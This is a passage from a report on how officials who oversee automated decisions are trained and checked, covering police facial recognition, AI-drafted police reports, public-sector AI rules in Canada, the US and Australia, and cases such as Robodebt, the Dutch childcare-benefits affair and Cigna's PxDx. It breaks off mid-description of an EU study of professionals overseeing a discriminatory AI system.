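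Standards for forensic examiners concentrate on method. FISWG, an international working group whose members include the FBI and London's Metropolitan Police, publishes training guidelines that cover anatomy, image science and law. Towler and colleagues point out that the guidelines cite no research showing that this training works. *Forensic Facial Comparison* (2021) recommends checking image quality first and then applying a procedure called ACE-V. An examiner analyses the images, compares them feature by feature and evaluates the result, and then someone else verifies it. The quality check is worth adopting even in forces without examiners, because it gives reviewers a routine reason to refuse a blurred still.

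The evidence favours selecting staff to compare faces by giving candidates a realistic test with known answers and assigning the best of them to the work. Overseers still need training in everything else they have to know, such as what a score means and what evidence an arrest requires. Most officers who receive a match will never be good at comparing faces, but they can learn to check other evidence, such as whether the suspect was at work on the day of the crime.

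### What UK forces require

In the UK, the most detailed professional guidance covers live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing expects trained staff to review every alert and asks chief officers to provide training materials on how to respond to an alert, the technology's capabilities, its effects on the people it scans, and the law on human rights, data protection and equality. The list does not include a test of whether staff can compare faces.

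The guidance also leaves out retrospective searches, like the one for the burglar. UK police run more than 25,000 of these a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and reported in August 2026 that they complied better with data-protection law when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*).

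British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) applies the guidance by setting requirements for separate roles. Operators, who monitor the alerts, must take a course from the software's supplier, and the force must sign them off as competent before they use the live system. The entry requirements are less demanding for engagement officers, who make the final decision on whether to approach someone. They must understand how the system performs and receive a full briefing before each deployment, but the policy specifies no course or sign-off for them.

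Both of them can see the camera image beside the watchlist photograph and discuss it. This doesn't amount to two separate verifications, though it is sensible teamwork on a busy station concourse. The policy puts more weight on the further checks officers should make next, since an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, a search or detention. If someone refuses to cooperate, an officer who genuinely believes they must act at once may use their powers first and check as soon as possible afterwards.

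UK police forces already plant test cases, but they do so to test facial recognition software rather than the staff who oversee it. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a force can put its own staff on a "Blue Watchlist" and send them through the crowd to see how many the system recognises. The force also calculates a false alert rate, the share of passers-by whom the system wrongly flags.

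The College describes accuracy as a combination of the technology and the human decision, but neither of these figures measures officers' decisions. The false alert rate is the same whether officers stop everyone the software wrongly flags or dismiss every wrong alert. A force could measure these decisions with an offline seeded-error test, which mixes known errors into a set of recorded alerts.

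A false alert rate measured per face scanned can also make an officer too trusting. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and reported 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The wrong alerts were 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned, but nearly 4 per cent of alerts. Officers deal only with alerts, so about one in 26 of the people they considered stopping would be the wrong person.

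In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. They probably had, but it would have added little evidence that he was the burglar, because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the burglar.

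In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised policy on live facial recognition. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, a campaigner, and Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the system confused him with his brother. The court found that the policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology.

The UK government plans to create a legal framework for police facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill, with a code of practice and a regulator that can pause deployments. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that forces will have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate. The announced plans concentrate on the software, but Parliament could require the same kind of evidence about the people who review its matches.

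### US rules since the Williams arrest

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven started using commercial or non-profit face recognition services without requiring training, and their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. By April 2023, two agencies required it. The FBI had recommended training for one service, but only 10 of the 196 staff who had used that service had completed the training.

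In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive that barred staff from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for enforcement action and required a human examiner to review the match. The Department of Justice adopted an interim policy that December. Both were internal rules, which a department can change without a vote in Congress. A training requirement alone would not ensure that examiners are competent, because an agency could meet it with a course like the ones that had no effect in Towler and colleagues' tests.

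Detroit's rules go further because Williams sued the city. In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted restrictions that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Before putting someone in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links that person to the crime.

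The department must also train its officers in the risks of face recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour. It agreed to review every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

The line-up rule is the most valuable part, though it binds only Detroit. It would have stopped the Williams case when the detective had only a photograph, and it works even if nobody involved is good at identifying faces.

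### Wrongful arrests and rulings in 2025 and 2026

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the US whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false facial recognition match. The true number could be much higher, because a case becomes known only if someone establishes that the match was false and makes it public. Nobody knows how many arrests began with a face search, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

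In Jacksonville, Florida, face recognition software rated Jalil Richardson an 85 per cent match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed him at work. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denied that face recognition had been the deciding factor, but Reason magazine found only one other investigative technique in the case, a photo line-up.

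Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that an officer in Fargo, North Dakota, checked a facial recognition match in a fraud case against Angela Lipps's licence photograph and social media accounts before seeking her arrest. The check relied on more photographs of the same face, but her bank records, which her lawyer later obtained, placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

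In another Jacksonville case, even a perfect examiner would not have prevented the arrest of the wrong man, because the face recognition match was correct. A man sent an undercover officer photographs that he had taken from the internet, and the police used face recognition to find the person in them. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that they arrested that person, a supermarket manager who had nothing to do with the messages. A judge and the prosecutors then let the case proceed, so the later checks also failed.

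In Reno, Nevada, a rookie officer arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 because a casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a banned customer, although Killinger carried several identity documents in a different name from the customer's. When the officer asked his supervisor for advice, the supervisor told him to make the arrest and check the fingerprints afterwards. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. Killinger's lawyers blame a failure to train. If they are right, the training should include supervisors, because junior officers who doubt a match will ask them for advice.

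In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing a detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the detective must pay.

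According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department already allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, so a sound written policy may not be enough. When a warrant application stems from a face recognition match, a department could require officers to name the independent evidence and have someone outside the investigation check it. Eurasia Review suggests that this person ask what would still connect the suspect to the crime if the algorithm's suggestion were removed, which is a useful test.

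### Signing a report that AI has drafted

In some forces, police also oversee AI that drafts incident reports from the sound recorded by an officer's body camera. The officer corrects and signs the report, which may later help a prosecutor decide whether to bring a charge.

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police reports drafted with AI to disclose its use and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was based on.

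The signature shows who vouches for the report, but an officer at the end of a long shift can sign a draft she has barely read. The duty to keep the first draft is more useful, because a supervisor can compare it with the final report and the recording to see whether the officer corrected the software's mistakes. If an officer has signed fifty drafts without changing a word, the supervisor can listen to a few of the recordings to find out whether the drafts were unusually accurate or she isn't checking them.

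## How are public officials prepared to oversee automated decisions?

Unlike a radiologist, a benefits caseworker usually has no personal licence to lose. She answers only to her agency, which also trains her, sets her targets and decides whether she is competent to oversee its AI model.

A caseworker may also handle many cases. If she spends five minutes on each file, she will review 90 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The right answer in each file depends on the facts and on the law, including what a statute means by "income" or "household". If the agency misreads the statute, a caseworker can follow the agency's instructions perfectly and still decide every case wrongly.

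A caseworker often never learns of her mistakes. A patient with a missed bleed is likely to come back to hospital, but a family that wrongly loses its benefits may go without them rather than appeal, because an appeal takes time, paperwork and some confidence that officials will listen. If one family in ten appeals, every appeal succeeds and the agency tells the caseworker about half the results, she learns of one in 20 of her mistakes, probably months later.

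### Canada: training that depends on the impact level

Canada's federal government requires more of staff when a decision can do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so it covers a fraud score that a caseworker reviews.

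Before launch, the official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The project's score places it at one of four levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment considers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them.

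| Level | Expected impact | Human involvement | Staff training | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Optional | None | Nobody |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Optional | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Nobody |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision | Documentation and compulsory courses | The deputy head of the department |
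| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This table shows the requirements as amended in April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out later revisions, including a requirement that departments approve the impact assessment as well as complete and publish it. Departments should therefore check the latest wording before planning training around the table.

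A sliding scale for training makes sense, since nobody needs a course to oversee a system that books appointments, but it makes a caseworker's training depend on how her department scores its own project. If the department expects to restore a wrongly stopped payment within weeks, it may score the project at Level II, where the system can stop the payment without her and her only training is a document. Restoring the payment would not undo the harm to a family evicted during those weeks. From Level II upwards, the department must also publish either the findings of an expert review of the system or the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

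The directive is clearer than the EU AI Act about the purpose of training, which is to enable employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations. Even at Level IV, though, the department only has to verify that staff have completed the training, not that they can do these things.

### The United States: an assessment that nobody has defined

The US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. The memorandum requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes AI is high-impact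 if an agency relies on it to decide whether people keep their benefits, to detect fraud or to impose penalties. As in the EU, a system stays in the category even if a human reviews its output.

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memoranda to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. That shared origin may help explain why the administration that issued M-25-21 kept a list of safeguards even as it told agencies to remove "bureaucratic" barriers to AI.

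As written, the training duty is the strictest of the three countries'. Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for operators, so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general AI course would not be enough for a caseworker who reviews fraud flags.

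The most promising part of the requirement is the word "assessment", which most naturally means that the agency has to find out whether its operators can do the job. However, the Office of Management and Budget does not define the term or set a pass mark, so an agency could claim that a five-question quiz is enough. Testing whether operators catch errors deliberately inserted into the system's output would also count, and would be much more informative.

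The memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" also includes an update that makes overseers' earlier training misleading. Each impact assessment must set out how the agency will reassess a system after such a change. An agency that took this seriously would retrain its caseworkers after a major update, although the memorandum doesn't explicitly require it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An understaffed agency might argue that training caseworkers would create such an impediment by taking them away from their cases. It would have to report the waiver within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary with its reasons, which journalists and claimants' lawyers could then challenge. Small, short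 pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

Agencies had 180 days to publish plans for complying with the memorandum. They had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact systems, and must stop using any system that does not comply. The deadline has passed, but that does not show that operators are now well trained. The public can see the plans, the annual inventories of AI systems and the summaries of waivers, but agencies need only be ready to report their training documentation to the Office of Management and Budget. A claimant may therefore be able to find out that an agency uses a fraud model, but not how its caseworkers performed when they were assessed.

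The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns that human review in federal agencies can be nominal and recommends giving designated officials the power to suspend a system altogether. It gives no figures on how often review is nominal, so it does not show how well agencies have carried out the memorandum.

M-25-21 also does not cover many of the officials who decide on benefits, because states run unemployment insurance, food benefits and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes). *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, of stronger frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. These frameworks include inventories, impact assessments and requirements for human review.

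### Australia: half an hour for everyone

Australia's federal government has chosen to give all staff a small amount of training. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most federal bodies. It gives agencies 12 months from that date to introduce mandatory training in responsible AI use for all staff. Version 1.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* only strongly recommended such training.

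The ready-made module that satisfies the new requirement takes 20 to 30 minutes. According to the current *Guidance for staff training on AI*, it introduces types of AI, prompts, checking outputs, handling sensitive information and remaining accountable, with an emphasis on generative AI. The module gives no instructions for particular technologies, so a caseworker can't learn from it where her agency's fraud model fails.

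The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* recommends that agencies add training for particular roles "as required", such as for staff who buy, develop, train or deploy AI systems. These examples do not clearly include caseworkers who review AI output all day. The document also recommends that agencies monitor completion rates, but only that they consider annual refresher training.

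Australia has stricter rules about who is accountable for a system. Under the old *Standard for accountable officials*, each agency named officials to implement the policy, but they were not responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI. The new *Standard for accountability* also requires an "accountable use case owner" for each use within the policy's scope. The owner must assess the impact of that use, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. Agencies must appoint these owners by December 2026, a year after the policy took effect.

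For a high-risk use, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires a designated board or senior executive to govern the system, and the agency using it to review it at least every 12 months. The owner of a high-risk use must personally be able to identify and manage risks, while the owner of an ordinary use may rely on someone else's expertise. Agencies can split ownership between a business manager and a technology manager. This brings in both kinds of knowledge, but each manager may leave a problem to the other.

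Under the Australian policy, agencies rate the risk of their own AI uses, whereas the US memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lists areas that need careful attention, including automated discretionary decisions and the profiling of individuals.

| Country | Training for a caseworker who oversees a fraud model | What the agency checks | Who answers for the system |
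|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | From none to recurring courses, depending on the level | Completion, at Level IV | The official in charge of the programme |
| United States | Periodic and specific to the system | Operators' ability, through an undefined "assessment" | The person who signs to accept the risk |
| Australia | A general module, with more if the agency sees a need | Completion rates | The accountable use case owner |

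### Following the algorithm, or following a stereotype

Much of this guidance focuses on the risk that officials will accept whatever the system produces. Officials might instead accept its advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe about a group of people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested both possibilities.

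Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform and evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the second and third experiments, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background to see whether people would follow a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype. They called this tendency selective adherence.

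| Experiment | Participants | More deference to an algorithm than to an expert? | More adherence when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The first result suggests that labelling advice as an algorithm's gives it no extra authority. It doesn't establish that people reject wrong outputs, because someone who defers far too readily to both algorithms and experts would show no difference between them. In the second experiment, the stereotype had much the same effect whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, so replacing a human adviser with an algorithm would not have removed the bias.

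The third experiment is harder to interpret. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory model, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the sample had also changed to people who make administrative decisions for a living, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If alertness was the reason, that is encouraging for trainers, but these civil servants had lived through a scandal that brought down their government, and trainers can't count on a half-hour module to have the same effect.

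In *‘Just like I thought’*, a related experiment, Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation that seems wrong to them, but they may also reject a fair one that contradicts a prejudice, so a fair model won't reliably correct a biased official.

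An agency could miss selective adherence if it measured only an average detection rate. Suppose its caseworkers catch 60 per cent of wrong fraud flags on families with Dutch names and 40 per cent on families with Moroccan names. If the two kinds of file are equally common, the overall rate is 50 per cent. The agency could find the gap by adding pairs of test files that are identical except for the name. It would need nearly 100 wrong flags of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual significance level. That is too many for one caseworker but manageable across a large team.

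Caseworkers may also become less vigilant over time. Spatola describes his own research, in which people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became less able to notice even obvious errors. An agency that judged a new system by its first three months might see faster decisions and no extra complaints while its staff were getting worse at catching mistakes. Spatola's article gives no effect sizes, so the size of the decline is unclear. But he makes two cheap and sensible recommendations: to test staff again after they have used a system for a while, and to train them in how they make decisions as well as in how to operate the tool.

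### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can later demand it back. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

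For some years one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who saw only the score could not have known that nationality had affected it.

A flag is very hard to dismiss when the caseworker is not told the reasons for it. A caseworker who knows that a missing childcare contract raised the score can look for the contract and close the case. If she sees only a high score, no single document can rule out a problem, and she may keep looking until she finds something. A file with a year of invoices, hours and payments will often contain a discrepancy, so her review could seem to confirm the flag even when the family had done nothing wrong. It is also doubtful whether checking a score in this way counts as the meaningful involvement that takes a decision outside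 Article 22 of the GDPR.

The authority read the law as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves might have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families suffered. A parliamentary committee called its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned in January 2021.

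The model caused only part of this. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and the teams did not need an algorithm to do so.

Better-trained caseworkers could have prevented part of the harm. With training about discrimination and access to the model's inputs, some would probably have questioned the use of nationality. If they had also reviewed randomly chosen applications, without knowing which ones were flagged, they would have seen how common small discrepancies are among honest families. But training could not have given them the reasons for a score, which the authority did not disclose, or the power to change an interpretation of the law that the highest court supported.

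The experience of the authority's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In 2017 she wrote a memorandum concluding that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice, and the memorandum became public only in 2020. Palmen had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but she lacked causal power.

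### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Averaging annual income works only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the scheme, she would appear to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, or A$13,000 in all, although she had reported everything correctly.

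Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw such a mismatch could settle the matter by asking the employer for payroll records. The scheme largely removed that check. Instead, the department asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply or no longer had the records, it could calculate a debt from the average. Because an officer no longer had to investigate each case, the department could do about as many reviews in a week as it had previously done in a year, roughly 20,000.

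Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Under the scheme, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals held in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those decisions or apply them to other people, and it continued to create debts from averages alone.

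Front-line staff also noticed the false debts. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to explain how the scheme was producing them, which she understood because she knew how officers had checked income before. Training more caseworkers to her standard would have produced more warnings like hers, but the scheme had removed the step at which a caseworker could stop a false debt. Restoring that step would have prevented much of the harm even without further training, because any competent officer with the payroll records could see which fortnights the student had worked.

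The consequences for officials came late and mostly affected senior staff. The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter of its report to refer some people to other bodies. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not penalise those who had already left the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

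Today's rules might not cover a similar scheme. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and dividing by 26 is such a rule, so a US federal agency could probably run Robodebt's calculation without meeting the memorandum's requirements for training and oversight. Canada's directive expressly includes rules-based systems. If a Canadian department rated the scheme at Level III, a person would have to make each final decision. That person could still approve false debts if the department had told them that averaging was lawful.

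Australian agencies must now give staff a way to report concerns about AI safety. Taylor managed to report hers, but it changed nothing, so an agency also needs someone outside the programme with the authority to suspend it and a duty to reply to whoever raised the concern. When a tribunal overturns a decision, the agency should send the ruling to the caseworker who made the decision, then look for other families the same reasoning applies to.

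## When does human oversight become a formality, and how can it be detected?

Robodebt removed most of the human review that could stop a false debt. An agency can also keep human review but make it useless, by giving the trained caseworker who checks every fraud flag so little time, information or freedom that she approves nearly all of them. Her record then looks much like that of a colleague who reads every file.

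### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents on how people should use or oversee such algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. It finds that the policies depend on people being able to do what is required of them, though most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

| What the policy requires | Green's objection |
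|---|---|
| No important decision by a machine alone | A token approval satisfies the wording, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes cases |
| An official who keeps her discretion | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | No policy defines it, and the usual ingredients, such as explanations of the output, have a poor record |

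Overseers sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. Police in London believed that live facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

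Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems respectable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult a score that can't change any.

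Oversight rules also let an agency take credit when an algorithm works and blame a caseworker when it doesn't. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service called the result only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

### Evidence before use, and the replies to Green

Green wants an agency to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight in writing before it uses either. He doesn't propose removing the people and letting the algorithm decide.

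The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police face recognition, for instance, however accurate it became. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
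| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |

The tests would start with lay people in a laboratory, because they are cheap to recruit, and then move on to practitioners. A benefits agency would have to show that its caseworkers decide better with the fraud model than without it. It would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local precedent is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

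Johann Laux agrees with much of this in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, but warns that testing needs a benchmark. People can agree to count deaths and injuries, but they disagree about what makes a benefits decision fair, so test results could give a false impression of certainty. An agency can reduce that problem by stating its standard of fairness openly, although claimants may still reject it.

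Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve people. *Better together* (2025) describes human involvement as a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do the overseeing. Sterz and colleagues disagree, arguing that oversight should not be an end in itself and has to make something better. This disagreement hardly matters for nominal oversight, because a claimant may value having a person decide her case but gains little if that person hasn't read it.

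The evidence is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors, and the later MASAI trial found that radiologists working with AI ran a good screening service. His advice to improve or drop any algorithm that needs many overrides is too simple, because a tool can beat its users on average and still need checking on outputs where a mistake would be very harmful, such as "no bleed".

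Despite these replies, there is still a case for testing oversight before relying on it. Publication doesn't guarantee good tests, though, because a city council could still approve a bad system on weak evidence.

### How competent people come to approve everything

Most overseers who approve everything probably didn't intend to. Approving takes a few seconds while disagreeing takes effort, usually because their employer has arranged the work that way.

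Suppose a caseworker has a target of 90 files a day at five minutes each, and each override adds 20 minutes of paperwork. If she overrides three flags, she loses an hour and finishes 12 files short. A colleague who overrides nothing meets the target and looks more productive. Green notes that some agencies also require a supervisor to approve each override, and he wants researchers to test the effects. This requirement may prevent some bad overrides, but it also gives caseworkers another reason to accept the system's flags.

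A caseworker may also have to judge a score without seeing the reasons for it, as officials did in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. She also rarely finds out when a quick approval has caused harm.

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that someone looks at for three to five seconds. The witness believed organisations often add this brief check to get around legal rules and human rights principles.

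### PxDx: 1.2 seconds a claim

The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on an even faster process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. Former employees said that when the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file.

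Cigna's internal records showed more than 300,000 such refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50. According to the records, one medical director made 121,000 refusals in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, at five minutes each.

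The savings depended on this speed. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests. Once doctors could refuse claims in bulk, refusing became cheaper than paying. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Debbie Day, a former medical director, later said that the speed of reviews affected raises and bonuses, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading* reports. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

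Cigna has also disputed the main account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denying that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also says the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment, but patients whose claims are rejected may still have to pay the bill.

In 2023, two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to GI & Hepatology News.

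If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have read the files. The figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because many of the claims may have fallen outside the patients' coverage. PxDx is also a fairly simple matching system, more than a decade old, and not what most people now mean by AI. But the case is a useful warning against relying on credentials, because the people who signed were licensed doctors, and more training wouldn't have helped them review files they didn't open.

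### Polish job centres: a power that staff rarely used

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* links the system to pressure on job centres to become more efficient after the financial crisis of 2007. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which in turn determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile had the least chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

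Staff could change a computed profile but rarely did, even though many job centres evidently had little faith in the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change.

Staff may also have used their judgement earlier in the process. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that front-line staff using the tool had to make many discretionary judgements about people, with no legal rules to guide them. Someone who asks the questions and types in the answers can influence the profile before the computer calculates it, and then has no need to change it. A count of changed profiles won't show this influence, and the unemployed person can't contest it because they won't know about it.

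Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. That objection would have applied even if staff had checked every profile carefully.

### Overseeing discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

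Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

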